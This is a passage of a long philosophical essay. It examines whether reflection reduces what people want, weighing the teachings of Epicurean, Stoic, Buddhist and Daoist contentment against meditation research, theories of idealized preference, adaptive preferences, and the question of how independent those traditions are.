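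Buddhist philosophers have long distinguished a learned belief in the self, which argument can remove, from an innate one, which only prolonged meditation can remove. None of the monastics in the study were long-term meditators. The results are therefore much weaker evidence against the Buddha's own claims, since he told Mahānāma that understanding alone wouldn't free him from greed. They are stronger evidence against the view, held by the early Stoics, that philosophical argument can change desires without help.

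The comparison has other limits. People weren't randomly assigned to monasteries, and monastics differ from Americans in many ways besides their beliefs about the self. The lay Tibetans are a better comparison, and they had the lowest fear of losing the self of any group that answered for itself. But the researchers didn't ask them the question about the medicine, so Tibetan culture might explain the monastics' answers to it. The question was also hypothetical. And someone who wants six more months of life may not want centuries more, so we can't tell whether the monastics' desire for life was insatiable.

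### Kinder, or kinder to oneself?

Practice may also change how much people want for others. *The limited prosocial effects of meditation* (Kreplin, Farias and Brazil, 2018) reviewed 22 randomized trials with 1,685 healthy adults and pooled results from 16 of them. Meditation had a moderate effect on how kindly people felt or behaved towards others, with a correlation of 0.26. It increased compassion and empathy but had no clear effect on aggression, prejudice or feelings of connection.

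The reviewers rated 61% of the trials as weak and none as strong. One team called a result marginally significant when it favoured meditation, but on the next page called a result with the same *p*-value not significant when it didn't. In nearly half of the trials, the teacher was also an author of the paper. The effect on compassion was 0.42 in those trials, but 0.26 and not statistically significant in trials with an outside teacher or a recording. This may be because an enthusiastic teacher teaches better, or because her pupils want to please her.

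The reviewers also emphasised that compassion didn't rise significantly compared with groups that did something active, such as watching a nature video. But the estimated effect was about the same against active groups (0.37) as against people on a waiting list (0.36). The estimate against active groups was less certain, and the true value could have been anywhere from slightly below zero to 0.78.

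A more basic problem is that many of these trials assessed compassion with a scale of *self*-compassion, which measures how kindly people treat themselves. People who learn to forgive themselves for small mistakes have gained something worthwhile, but that does not in itself help others in need.

How people behave towards others is more telling. The meta-analysis *Does Mindfulness Training Without Explicit Ethics-Based Instruction Promote Prosocial Behaviors?* pools 29 effects from studies with 3,100 participants. Mindfulness training increased helpful behaviour by about 0.43 of a standard deviation. People became more likely to help someone who was suffering, but not reliably more likely to give generously or help with an ordinary task. The most dependable results came from single sessions with the test straight afterwards, so they show how people act while still in the mood the exercise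 created and are weak evidence of what they will want a year later.

Donations are the closest thing in these trials to Amos's grain. *Effects of loving-kindness meditation on prosocial behavior* reports three experiments with a practice in which people silently wish themselves and others well. Participants felt more love than those who had only concentrated on their breathing, but the effects on their giving to strangers were mixed. When the researchers combined their results with seven earlier studies, for a total of 683 people, they found a small-to-medium effect on helpful behaviour.

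Longer compassion training looks more promising. *Spreading positive change*, a review of the social benefits of meditation, describes a programme of up to nine months in which compassion practice increased altruistic behaviour. This is far closer to what a monk does than a ten-minute recording is, but people who sign up for nine months of compassion training probably already care about others more than most.

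The content of a course also seems to matter. In Ramstetter and colleagues' experiment with 500 Americans, ten minutes of loving-kindness meditation made Republicans less hostile towards the other party, while ten minutes of mindfulness without loving-kindness made Democrats take a more human-centred view of nature. *The Moderating Role of Personality* (Furnell, Van Gordon and Elander, 2025) compared courses with different amounts of traditional Buddhist content. Anxious people became more helpful when the course included practices aimed at wisdom as well as ethical ones. These findings concern only some of the participants, so they need repeating, but they fit the complaint that secular courses leave out the parts of Buddhism meant to change how people treat one another.

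Even the favourable results reveal little about how much people come to want for others. Someone who helps one stranger in pain after learning to meditate may be no more willing than before to pay twice as much to help twice as many people. To find out whether meditation makes people more like Amos, researchers would have to vary the number of people in need and see whether donations rise in proportion.

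### Proud of being humble

Jochen Gebauer and colleagues found that meditation increased self-enhancement, the tendency to have an inflated view of oneself (summary reproduced in Bownds, 2018, *Meditation quiets the ego?*). Meditation might also have been expected to weaken the desire to outrank other people, the self-regarding want that is hardest to satisfy. The researchers followed 162 meditators for four weeks and compared their answers in meditation and control conditions. A separate experiment found the same effect for yoga. The inflated view also helped to explain why practice made people feel better.

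Gebauer's explanation is that people base their self-esteem on whatever they work at. A violinist who practises every day comes to care about being a good violinist, and a meditator about being a good meditator or a humble person. The results have held up better than many in psychology. *Mind-Body Practices and Self-Enhancement* reports preregistered replications of both experiments, with 97 yoga students and 300 university students in Canada, and they supported the original conclusions.

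Both teams studied modern Western practitioners, and people who grew up with these traditions might practise differently. In the Association for Psychological Science article *Yoga and Meditation May Enhance, Not Diminish, Our Sense of Self*, Gebauer accepts that this is possible but thinks it unlikely. The Buddha apparently saw that contented monks might look down on others, since he told them not to.

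People can have an inflated opinion of themselves without wanting a higher rank. A man who is sure that he is the calmest person in the office may feel no need to compete for promotion. But if his contentment depends on being calmer than his colleagues, it will suffer when one of them seems calmer than he is.

### Monasteries that grew rich

The longest test of these teachings took place in monasteries, where people tried to live by them for centuries. In *Buddhism in Chinese Society*, the historian Jacques Gernet describes Chinese monasteries between the fifth and tenth centuries that owned large estates, ran water mills and oil presses, and lent out grain and cloth at interest. Vows restricted what a monk could own, but not what his monastery could. Lay people gave monasteries land and money to earn merit for their next lives, and because the community kept these gifts permanently, its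 wealth tended to grow. Some monks also made loans on their own account, so taking vows didn't always stop individuals from seeking wealth. In 845 the emperor Wuzong, who wanted the monasteries' wealth and their tax-exempt workers, closed more than 4,600 of them and sent about 260,000 monks and nuns back to lay life.

Unlike Seneca, a monk in a rich monastery could truthfully say that none of the fortune was his. He might be content with one robe and a bowl of rice while his abbot bought another mill. Greed only partly explains why monasteries kept acquiring wealth. One monastery in the Tang capital, Chang'an, ran a fund called the Inexhaustible Treasury, which paid for temple repairs, religious offerings and relief for the poor. These needs continued however little the monks wanted for themselves.

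## Is learned contentment an idealized preference or an adaptation?

A monk who is happy with one robe may have understood that a second wouldn't make his life better. Or he may have spent thirty years among people who praised him for owning only one, or taken his vows because he couldn't afford a second. His contentment has to come from understanding to be evidence of what better-informed people would want. Philosophers have defined idealized preferences in several ways, and not all of their definitions agree on whether the monk's preference qualifies.

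### Therapy, advice and imagination

Richard Brandt's definition, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), comes closest to what the ancient schools did with their pupils. In what he called "cognitive psychotherapy", a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as she can and at moments when they might change a desire. If she still has the desire afterwards, it is rational for her, whatever its object. Suppose Walter went hungry as a child and now fills his cellar with tins that he never opens. Each time he reaches for another tin in the shop, he pictures the full shelves at home. If the urge to buy fades after a few months, Brandt would call it irrational.

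Epictetus's students did something similar when they practised saying that money isn't a good thing. But Brandt wanted the reflection to be "value-free", relying on facts rather than a teacher's prestige, rewards, evaluative language or an artificially relaxed state of mind. The ancient schools broke these rules. Epictetus's students were rehearsing a value judgment, Buddhist monks used deep calm, and Seneca reports that Epicurus told a follower to do everything as if Epicurus were watching.

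Facts can also mislead if they are vivid enough. A guest who spends a dinner party picturing the other guests digesting their food may never want to attend another, though she was right to enjoy the company. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* argues more generally that Brandt confuses conditioning, which changes a person's associations, with deliberation, in which she weighs reasons. On this view, his method identifies psychologically healthy desires rather than rational ones. The complaint applies equally to Marcus Aurelius, who reminded himself that his robe was coloured with shellfish blood but not that it was warm.

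In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton replaces the therapy with an adviser. He imagines a person with complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings, who reasons perfectly about how to get what he wants. Railton then asks what this improved version would want himself to want if he had to return to his old condition. Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick, craves milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton doesn't ask what the adviser wants for himself, because the two may have different needs. The adviser, for example, doesn't need more information.

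This makes the adviser less helpful for judging contentment than he seems. Suppose a prisoner with twenty years left to serve longs for the sea. An adviser who knew that she would never get out early might well want her to stop longing for it. Losing the desire would then be good for her, but she wouldn't have discovered that the sea isn't worth seeing. Because the advice depends on her being in prison, we can't infer from it what she would want if she were free.

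David Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defines values as whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. For him, valuing something means wanting to want it, and conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it, meaning we grasp what it would be like. A man who has never been rich and associates wealth only with the fear of burglars cannot judge whether wealth is worth having. But a beginner who still wants a bigger house can already value contentment, if she has imagined it well and wishes she wanted less.

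### Why should the wiser self decide?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks why anyone should defer to these improved selves. A shopper who isn't sure whether a coat is black or navy takes it to the window because daylight shows the colour it already has. But if things are valuable only because people would have certain attitudes to them, there is no prior value for better conditions to reveal. Enoch wants a reason to give attitudes formed in those conditions more weight than ordinary ones, beyond the fact that idealizing tends to give the answers we like.

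Railton can partly avoid the problem, because he thinks Lonnie's physical condition makes clear fluids good for him, and that Lonnie-Plus only recognizes this. He also points out that people usually wonder whether they want the right thing because they suspect they know too little. Learning that they would still want it with full information would therefore ease a doubt they already had.

Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, gives Bernard Williams's example of someone who wants to drink a glass of petrol, thinking it is gin. Better information serves her existing desire for gin. It is harder to say why she should listen to an improved self who has stopped caring about gin, parties and her friends.

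The ancient schools had an easy answer to Enoch because they thought there were facts about what is good for the sage to discover. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) reports James Griffin's view that it is reasonable to desire only what is desirable or good. The Stoics would have agreed. They trusted the sage because she was right about what is good, not because she had followed an approved procedure. But someone who doubts that she is right can't treat her attitudes as independent evidence of what is good.

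Connie Rosati raised a different doubt in 1995, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. An adviser can easily compare liquorice ice cream with peach, because eating one doesn't turn him into a different person. But it takes a different sort of person to appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others than to appreciate a life of resolute obtuseness. Rosati thinks an adviser who could fully appreciate both would be so adaptable that he would have no character left on which to base a preference.

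Contentment raises this problem sharply. A stamp collector who finally buys the stamp she has wanted for twenty years feels a delight that depends on those years of wanting. To compare her life with an arahant's, an adviser would need to know what it is like to have her desire and what it is like to have no craving at all, and then judge between them from a particular person's point of view. Norlin replies that Rosati hasn't shown such an adviser to be impossible. He also suggests that Rosati might accept a more modest standard, where "full information" means all that the person is capable of knowing.

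### Four tests

Even without settling these disputes, we can tell better cases of learned contentment from worse ones by asking four questions.

One way to tell whether the change comes from information or from conditioning is to check whether the same exercise would work in reverse. If Marcus could have trained himself to adore purple by repeating every morning that only emperors may wear it, which was nearly true, then his actual change in attitude probably came more from the repetition than from the facts.

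*Does the contentment depend on premises the person may reject?* If a man stops worrying about money because he expects the world to end soon, other people need not share his reason.

*Does the person know both ways of living?* In *Becoming a Vampire*, the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines someone who is offered the chance to become a vampire. She can't know what it would be like without becoming one, so she can't choose in the usual way, by imagining each future and comparing them. Paul thinks many of life's big decisions are like this. A layman wondering about life without craving is in much the same position, and so is a monk who entered the monastery at six and is asked about wealth.

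*Does the person approve of the change both before and after?* In Paul's example, the friends who have already become vampires love it, but their approval shows little if becoming a vampire also changes what people approve of. Paul calls this possibility mental corruption in *The Paradox of Empathy*. A commitment to truth requires people to be open to evidence against their beliefs, but some experiences might damage the judgment needed to assess it. Approval beforehand partly guards against this, but a recruit may agree to a training that he has misunderstood.

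### Verdicts on the four schools

The contentment taught by **Epicureanism** is well informed, at least about food and fame. The pupil stops wanting a statue because he has lost the false belief behind the desire, and he can test the claim that bread gives great pleasure to a hungry person by eating some when he is hungry. Memorizing the master's maxims is closer to conditioning, but a pupil can also argue with them. He knows both plain and luxurious living, because Epicurus allowed occasional feasts. He also approves of the change in advance, since he came to the Garden to be rid of his fears.

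The Epicurean argument is weakest in its premises. A Christian who expects a last judgment can't accept that death is nothing to her, and plenty of people who do expect to stop existing reject the claim that freedom from pain is the greatest pleasure. Both groups can still agree that statues and other marks of luxury or renown aren't worth much. So an Epicurean's lack of interest in luxury and renown is probably an idealized preference, or close to one, while his lack of interest in a longer life is idealized only if his theory of pleasure is true.

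**Stoicism** depends much more on its premises. Clara stopped minding about the manager's job because she accepted that only virtue is good. Epictetus also taught his students to welcome whatever happened because a rational god had arranged it. An atheist doesn't have that reason to welcome a shipwreck. Marcus sometimes considered that the world might be only atoms and chance, and told himself to behave well either way, which may be sound advice but isn't a reason to welcome misfortune.

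Approval is also a difficulty. Most parents would like to be calmer, but many would refuse the training if they were told that afterwards they wouldn't grieve if their child died. Those who completed it would presumably be glad they had, like the vampires. On the stricter view of idealization, which doesn't allow a change in fundamental values, their new preferences wouldn't count. A more modest result might pass the tests for a non-Stoic, namely that losing money matters much less than it seemed to.

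It is hard to tell whether **Buddhism** passes the first test, because meditation may supply information that no book can. A person who watches a pleasant feeling turn into a craving has learned about craving firsthand, which is better than the imaginative acquaintance Lewis asks for. But years of training also change habits, and might do so whether or not the doctrine is true. Railton admits that his own theory faces a version of this problem, since giving someone the knowledge needed to correct his wants may disturb his psychology in ways that change those wants.

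Belief in rebirth also matters, because someone who expects to die and be reborn countless times has far more reason to give up concerts than someone who expects to die once. Raṭṭhapāla passes the last two tests, since he had known wealth and had starved himself for permission to leave it. The cured leper, who remembers the fire, would also pass them, but a child whose parents gave him to a monastery doesn't. Losing an everyday craving by observing it looks like a good case of an idealized preference, because it relies on few premises and the person can compare before with after. I would leave open whether the end of all craving is one too, because the only people who could report on it are those whose judgment it has changed most.

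**Daoism** needs the fewest doubtful premises, since *zhizu* doesn't depend on providence or an afterlife. A villager who sees through the craze for green pebbles has lived both with the desire and without it, and Xu You knew roughly what he was refusing. Their contentment is a good candidate for an idealized preference, provided that natural wants are as small as the *Daodejing* assumes.

But Yan Hui has forgotten his standards, so he can't approve of the result. The people the ruler keeps from seeing jade fail both of the last two tests.

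### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes walks off saying they are sour. Perhaps the four schools taught people to do the same. Most people in the ancient world had no chance of becoming rich or safe, and a philosophy that implied they were missing nothing would have comforted them.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) distinguishes adaptive preferences from "character planning". An adaptive preference forms without the person's knowledge, because it is uncomfortable to go on wanting what one can't get. In character planning, a person deliberately shapes her desires to fit her views about which desires are worth having. Elster gave Stoic and Buddhist philosophy as examples of character planning. He also suggested ways to tell the two apart. Someone with an adaptive preference disparages what she can't have, as the fox does with the grapes, whereas a character planner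 tries to think better of what she has. An adaptive preference tends to reverse when circumstances do, while a learned one should last. And if a person could have the thing and still doesn't want it, lack of opportunity can't explain her preference.

Elster's distinction answers the charge that the schools' pupils were unknowingly deceiving themselves, but it doesn't show that the schools were right. A prisoner who deliberately trains herself to stop missing the sea is planning her character, but she is doing it because she can't reach the sea, just as the fox gave up the grapes because he couldn't reach them. We need to know whether she would have begun the training if she had been free to leave.

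Imagine a poor Epicurean labourer called Dion, who lives on barley bread. He has a strong motive to believe that rich men get no more pleasure from dinner than he does. If he says that their fish is disgusting, he sounds like the fox calling the grapes sour. If he says that it smells wonderful and he'd gladly have some, but that bread is fine, he sounds like Epicurus asking for his pot of cheese. His behaviour after inheriting a fortune would be better evidence than anything he could say while poor. If he hired a cook within the year and couldn't bear to let her go, his earlier contentment was probably an adaptation.

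Marcus Aurelius is much harder to explain as a case of sour grapes, since he could have all the purple robes he wanted. According to an ancient biography, which isn't very reliable, he was already sleeping on the ground in a philosopher's cloak at about eleven, until his mother persuaded him to use a bed. His family was rich, so even then he wasn't adapting to poverty.

But even he could not keep most of his many children from dying before him. In his notes he tells himself that where another man prays not to lose his child, he should pray not to be afraid of losing him. Here he is in the prisoner's position, since he was training himself not to mind something he had no power to prevent. So although his attitudes to purple robes and to his children's deaths came from the same exercises, only the first is fairly good evidence of what an informed person would want.

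The Buddha would be the best example if we could trust the story. In the familiar version, he is a king's son whose father hides old age, sickness and death from him. He then sees an old man, a sick man and a corpse, and leaves his palace to look for a way out of suffering. In this version, he had known luxury firsthand, changed his mind because of new information, and left by choice.

However, this story is legend. The fullest early version is a poem by Aśvaghoṣa, who lived some centuries after the events, and the Buddha's people seem to have been governed by a council of leading families rather than a hereditary king. He may still have grown up in comfort and given it up. Storytellers had good reason to exaggerate his wealth, because nobody could suspect a teacher who had renounced three palaces of never having been offered luxury.

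### Different routes, different ends

The tests so far assume there is a fact about what a person would want after enough reflection. There may be no such fact, because "enough reflection" could mean many things. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* lists several kinds of idealization, including full information, vivid imagination, the removal of biases, and a long process of argument or voting among representatives of different perspectives. These could easily give different results. For example, a mother's special love for her own daughter might be removed as a bias, or the representatives might vote to keep it.

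Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that if there is no objectively correct way to idealize preferences, each person would have to reflect in whatever way she now prefers, and her way will differ from other people's. The differences lie in what the essay calls "free parameters", such as how much weight she gives to intuitions about cases or to simple principles, which arguments persuade her, and whether she is willing to end up far from where she started. People who begin with similar views may therefore end up far apart if they reflect for long enough, just as two people who leave the same spot are bound to be close together after ten metres but may not be after a hundred miles.

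Horne gives the example of Greenie, who wants health, friends, intellectual stimulation and, above all, to protect the environment. One idealized version of Greenie is a gentle marine biologist, while another blows up power stations and finds the work fulfilling. Both have made the most of the same original desires, and each would find the other repulsive. Horne concludes that the actual Greenie is free to choose which of them to listen to.

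The order in which a person learns things might also matter. Railton hoped to reach the fully informed adviser through a series of small changes in belief, but he conceded that it was a "big if" whether their order makes no difference. Suppose Naomi reads Epicurus first and finds that she needs very little for herself. Her fears are gone, so she sees no reason to study further, as Epicurus predicted, and she never opens Śāntideva. If she had begun with Śāntideva, she would have come to care about thousands more people, and reading Epicurus afterwards would have reduced only what she wanted for herself. Contentment can stop people from looking further, so more people will end up content under a procedure that lets them stop when they feel satisfied than under one that makes them carry on.

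Procedures also differ in what they give people to think about. Horne points out that information can remove a desire, as with the petrol, but can also create one. Someone who has never heard of kiwi fruit might love it if she tried it. The four schools mostly examined desires their pupils already had and asked which to keep. None had pupils try a wide range of new things to find out which were worth wanting. Doing so would probably have left them with more desires.

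This weakens predictions in both directions. A Buddhist can't claim that reflection in general would end people's cravings, only that Buddhist reflection would. Someone who expects reflective people to want galaxies has also assumed a procedure, perhaps one that emphasizes consistency at every scale and doesn't include meditation. Even if there were an objectively correct procedure, we would still have to find out which one it was.

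People might all come to want less, or all come to want more, while disagreeing about nearly everything else.

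## What does the agreement of four traditions show?

All four schools expected reflection to reduce what people want for themselves. The claim that reflection *always* makes people harder to satisfy is false if even one pupil came to want less through sound reasoning and did not come to want something bigger instead. These schools have had so many pupils that there was very probably at least one like this.

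Hardly anyone claims that reflection always makes people harder to satisfy, though. The more plausible claim is that it usually does, and testing that requires a sample of people or schools chosen without regard to what they ended up wanting. These four schools are not such a sample, because they were chosen for recommending contentment. They may also have learned from one another, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent schools would be.

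### Two schools in one city

Epicurus opened his school in Athens in about 306 BCE, and Zeno began teaching there a few years later. Zeno's followers, the Stoics, met under a painted colonnade in the main public square, according to the Buddhist magazine Tricycle. Zeno had studied with Crates, a homeless Cynic philosopher. The Cynics admired Socrates, who reportedly looked at the goods in the market and remarked how many things he could do without. Epicurus was less fond of Socrates, but he developed his account of pleasure partly in opposition to the Cyrenaics, whose founder had been an associate of Socrates. The Epicureans and Stoics both had to answer the sceptics who took over Plato's Academy.

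They also read each other. Seneca quotes Epicurus often, and explained that he went into the other camp "as a spy, not a deserter".

Agreement can be more impressive when it comes from rivals. The Stoics tried to refute Epicurus on pleasure and had reason to do the same on luxury, so perhaps they found little there to refute. But both schools assumed that a happy life must be safe from bad luck, which may be a mistake. Epictetus advised people to desire only what they had a solid hope of getting, just as someone can avoid defeat by entering only contests he can't lose. Anyone who demands this safety will end up with small wants, because large ones depend on luck. Someone who thought just as hard but was willing to risk disappointment might want a great deal.

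### The naked wise men

The Greek philosopher Pyrrho may have connected the Greek schools with India. He was a generation older than Epicurus and reportedly travelled to India with Alexander the Great's army, where he met "naked wise men". Diogenes Laertius claims that Pyrrho's philosophy grew out of this meeting, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pyrrho* finds the basis for this claim unclear. Pyrrho returned to Greece and won followers, who learned to hold no firm opinions about the nature of things and expected ataraxia as a result. He seems to have known Nausiphanes, who taught Epicurus, so an Indian idea could have reached Epicurus through Pyrrho and Nausiphanes alone.

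Christopher Beckwith argued in 2015 that the wise men were early Buddhists. Bryn Mawr Classical Review's *Greek Buddha* (2016) sets out his case. Pyrrho's follower Timon reports that Pyrrho described things with three adjectives, which Beckwith takes to mean roughly "undifferentiated", "unstable" and "undecided". Beckwith matches them to the three marks Buddhists find in everything: it has no fixed self, it is unsatisfactory and it doesn't last. Pyrrho and the Buddhists both taught people to give up fixed views and promised peace of mind. *Pyrrhonian Buddhism* likewise argues that the wise men very probably included Buddhists.

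Dhivan Thomas Jones is less convinced. In *Pyrrho and the Buddha*, he accepts that the parallels are real but points out that there is no direct evidence of what Pyrrho learned in India, if anything. Beckwith rejects the Buddhist scriptures as too late to be reliable, then treats Pyrrho's philosophy as the earliest evidence of what Buddhists taught, so the early Buddhism he reconstructs will naturally resemble that philosophy. The later scriptures are full of karma and rebirth, which the Pyrrhonists didn't teach. The Buddha's monks also wore robes, so naked ascetics more probably belonged to some other group, although the Greek word for "naked" could also mean "lightly dressed".

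The Greeks did not need to get the ideal of calm from India. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Democritus, whom Pyrrho admired, already had a similar ideal. The encyclopedia is more open to the idea that Indians influenced Pyrrho's toughness. He reportedly didn't flinch during surgery, which was unusual even among Greek philosophers, and some training from the Indians might explain it.

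Even if Pyrrho brought Buddhist ideas back to Greece, he can't have given Epicurus the argument for a limit to desire. Pyrrho seems to have stayed calm by not believing that anything was really good or bad. Epicurus was sure that pleasure was good, trusted his senses, and argued from hunger and thirst that a person needs little. The contact could help explain why both Buddhists and Epicureans valued an untroubled mind, but not why they thought wealth wouldn't provide one.

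The early Daoists are probably the most independent of the four traditions. Beckwith also claims that Daoism came from Buddhism, and that Laozi's traditional name, Lao Dan, is a Chinese version of the Buddha's name, Gautama. If he were right about everything, there would be little more than one independent tradition. But the Guodian slips were buried by about 300 BCE, more than three centuries before the first reliable signs of Buddhism in China.

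### One Chinese word for two ideals

Later Chinese Buddhists were much less independent. In about 224 CE, the scholar Zhi Qian and several colleagues translated the *Dhammapada*, a collection of verses that Buddhists attribute to the Buddha. In his preface, translated in *Four Challenges Faced by Early Chinese Buddhist Translators* (2023), Zhi Qian recalls finding a colleague's draft inelegant. A monk from India replied that the Buddha's meaning needed no decoration, and everyone present backed the monk by quoting Laozi's saying that trustworthy words are not beautiful.

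So these translators had the *Daodejing* in mind when they chose Chinese words for Buddhist ideas. They translated *santuṭṭhi* as *zhizu*. Koh quotes the best-known example, a verse saying that contentment is the greatest wealth. A Chinese reader would have recognised in it the *Daodejing*'s line that people who know what is enough are rich.

The comparison with wealth is already in the Pali verse, so the translators didn't invent it. Indians and Chinese seem to have come up with it separately, which makes it a real point of agreement between the two traditions. After the translation, however, a Chinese monk who praised *zhizu* was repeating both traditions at once. Many people had begun to mix them even earlier. In the second century, Emperor Huan made offerings to Laozi and the Buddha together, and some Daoists later claimed that Laozi had gone west and taught the Indians himself. But Pu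 (2023) discusses a third-century author who wrote that the Buddhist scriptures resembled the *Laozi* in some ways and differed in others.

### Traditions in which desire grows

It is easy to find traditions in which reflection makes people want more. In Plato's *Symposium*, Socrates recounts the priestess Diotima's teaching that love is the desire to possess the good for ever. A young man starts by loving one beautiful body. He notices that other bodies are beautiful in the same way, and goes on to love minds, then laws and customs, then knowledge, until he sees Beauty itself, which many readers identify with the Good. At each step he understands more and wants something greater.

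The young man mainly wants this for himself, though Diotima expects him to produce virtue and fine ideas along the way. His desires also become less expensive as he climbs. She says that nobody who has seen Beauty itself would measure it against gold or clothes. Plato therefore agrees with Epicurus about luxury, but they disagree about immortality. Diotima thinks that anyone who wants the good forever must also want immortality, a wish Epicurus promised to cure.

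Plato's lover reaches the top of his ascent, but according to Gregory of Nyssa, in *Moses and the Vision of God*, the ascent to God has no top. Gregory, a fourth-century bishop in what is now Turkey, wondered why Moses asked to see God after they had already spoken as friends. He answered that nobody can see God in a way that ends the desire to see him, and that Moses got what he asked for by continuing to want it.

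*Gregory of Nyssa* (Nemo's Library, 2018) reproduces Gregory's argument for this. He reasons that a good thing has no limit except where its opposite begins, as life stops at death. God is perfect goodness and has no limit, so people who share in that goodness will never stop desiring it. Bread satisfies hunger, but he thinks each glimpse of God makes the soul want to see more.

This want is for oneself and has no end, but it requires almost nothing material. Gregory compares the soul's ascent to a boulder rolling down a mountain, because both speed up unless something blocks them. Earthly desire is what blocks the soul. Someone with Gregory's desire for God could live on less than Epicurus did. By the definition used for Ruth and Amos, such a desire isn't insatiable, because more resources wouldn't help to satisfy it.

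Gregory's argument depends on an infinite God, but curiosity may work in a similar way without one, since each answer can raise new questions. Curiosity can become expensive, however. Someone who starts by watching the stars from a hillside may end up wanting an enormous telescope.

The Mohists, who followed the fifth-century BCE Chinese thinker Mozi, wanted much more for other people. Mozi imagines a man who is leaving for a war and must entrust his parents, wife and children to one of two friends. One cares about other people's families as much as his own, and the other doesn't. Mozi says even a man who mocks impartial concern would choose the impartial friend. This shows that people want *others* to be impartial, but it doesn't give them a reason to be impartial themselves. Still, anyone Mozi did persuade would have come to care about far more people through reflection.

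That concern did call for more resources. The Mohists judged policies by whether they made the state richer, more orderly and more populous. Mozi says that a ruler can double his state's wealth by cutting useless spending, but that doubling the population is hard, so he recommends early marriage. Chapter 80 of the *Daodejing* describes nearly the opposite ideal, a small state with few people. The Mohists wanted very little for themselves. The last chapter of the *Zhuangzi* describes them wearing coarse clothes and working day and night, and suggests that few people could stand it.

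The classical utilitarians, who thought that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness, went further. Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) held that an extra pound brings a rich man less happiness than a poor one. He therefore agreed with Ruth that one household's needs run out, but because he counted everybody's happiness equally, he agreed with Amos about the world. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick applied this to population. If a valley can support 100 people with a happiness of 10 each, or 200 with a happiness of 6, he would choose the 200, because their total happiness is 1,200 rather than 1,000. On this view, more resources are always useful if they can support more happy people.

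Another utilitarian, John Stuart Mill, also thought understanding could make people harder to satisfy in their own lives. He wrote that "a being of higher faculties requires more to make him happy", and that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. He had poetry, friendship and thought in mind, which needn't cost much, so we can infer little from his view about whether thoughtful people would want more money.

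None of these four traditions teaches that reflective people will want more luxury for themselves, and three plainly oppose it. But they conflict with the idea that reflection reduces overall desire. The Mohists and the utilitarians also conflict with the idea that reflective people would need fewer resources, since both wanted more for others.

### Sixteen to one, or nothing

Suppose a tradition is twice as likely to teach contentment if reflection usually reduces people's wants as it is if reflection doesn't. A reader who has no idea whether reflection does this starts at even odds. After learning that one tradition teaches contentment, she should move to 2 to 1. Four independent traditions would take her to 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%.

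If the Stoics taught only what any Greek school of the time would have taught, she should count the Greeks once, which leaves three traditions and odds of 8 to 1. If Pyrrho also brought Epicurus the essential ideas from India, she has only two independent traditions, one Indian and Greek and the other Chinese, and the odds fall to 4 to 1, or 80%. Doubling the odds for each tradition is only an illustration, since nobody knows how much one tradition should count.

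These calculations assume that she came across the traditions without looking for contentment. Suppose instead that she asked a librarian for four traditions that teach people to want less. He could have found four whether reflection usually reduces wants or hardly ever does. Their agreement is then no evidence either way, so she should stay at even odds. She can still learn from their arguments, whose quality doesn't depend on how she found them.

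The same librarian could have filled another shelf with Plato, Gregory, Mozi and Bentham, so that shelf isn't evidence of what usually happens either. A fairer sample would include every school active in a given place and time. In Athens around 300 BCE, these would include the followers of Plato and Aristotle as well as the Cynics, Cyrenaics, Epicureans and Stoics. Most of them thought people cared too much about money. In China, Confucius praised his student Yan Hui for staying cheerful in a shabby lane on a bowl of rice and a gourd of water, and the Mohists condemned luxury. The Legalists, who advised rulers to control people through rewards and punishments, mostly expected people to go on wanting rewards.

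Traditions like these would tend to favour wanting little for oneself, though neighbouring schools influence one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent schools. They would disagree much more about how much to want for others.

### Whose books survived

Even a complete list of the known schools would leave out many people who reflected. A merchant who thought carefully about his life and decided he wanted a second ship had no particular reason to write a treatise about it. Teachers and monks wrote or memorised treatises, and they had often already given up wealth, which gave them a motive to believe the sacrifice was worth it.

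Later generations then chose what to keep. In India, a school of materialists called the Cārvākas taught that death is the end and that people should enjoy themselves while they can. Nearly all their writings are lost, and we know them mainly through their opponents. The books of the Cyrenaics are lost too. Buddhist monasteries, by contrast, had centuries to copy scriptures that praised the monastic life.

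Schools that taught contentment didn't always do well, however. Medieval Christians, many of whom believed Seneca had been a friend of Saint Paul, copied his works, but most of Epicurus's books were lost. His three main letters survive because Diogenes Laertius included them in a biography. The Mohist school died out, and its book survived largely because Daoists had included it in their canon.

Hedonism may also have lost followers because it worked badly. If people who borrowed money to pay for pleasures tended to regret it, the disappearance of the Cārvākas would be some evidence in favour of contentment. But a school also needs organisation and money to last, and people who live for today are unlikely to provide either.

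Rulers also had a reason to like teachings of contentment, since subjects who want little are less likely to rebel over taxes. But some evidence fits this explanation poorly. O'Neill (2026), in *Natural but not ziran*, argues that the *Daodejing* asks the ruler himself to know what is enough and when to stop, so that the people's lives can unfold without interference. The Buddha blamed crime on rulers who let people stay poor. The emperor Domitian found philosophers troublesome enough to expel them from Rome, including Epictetus.

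But a ruler could support such a teaching without applying all of it to himself. Ashoka, who governed most of India in the third century BCE and did more than any other king to spread Buddhism, conquered the country of Kalinga. In an inscription, he says that 100,000 people died in the fighting and that he deeply regrets it, but he kept Kalinga.
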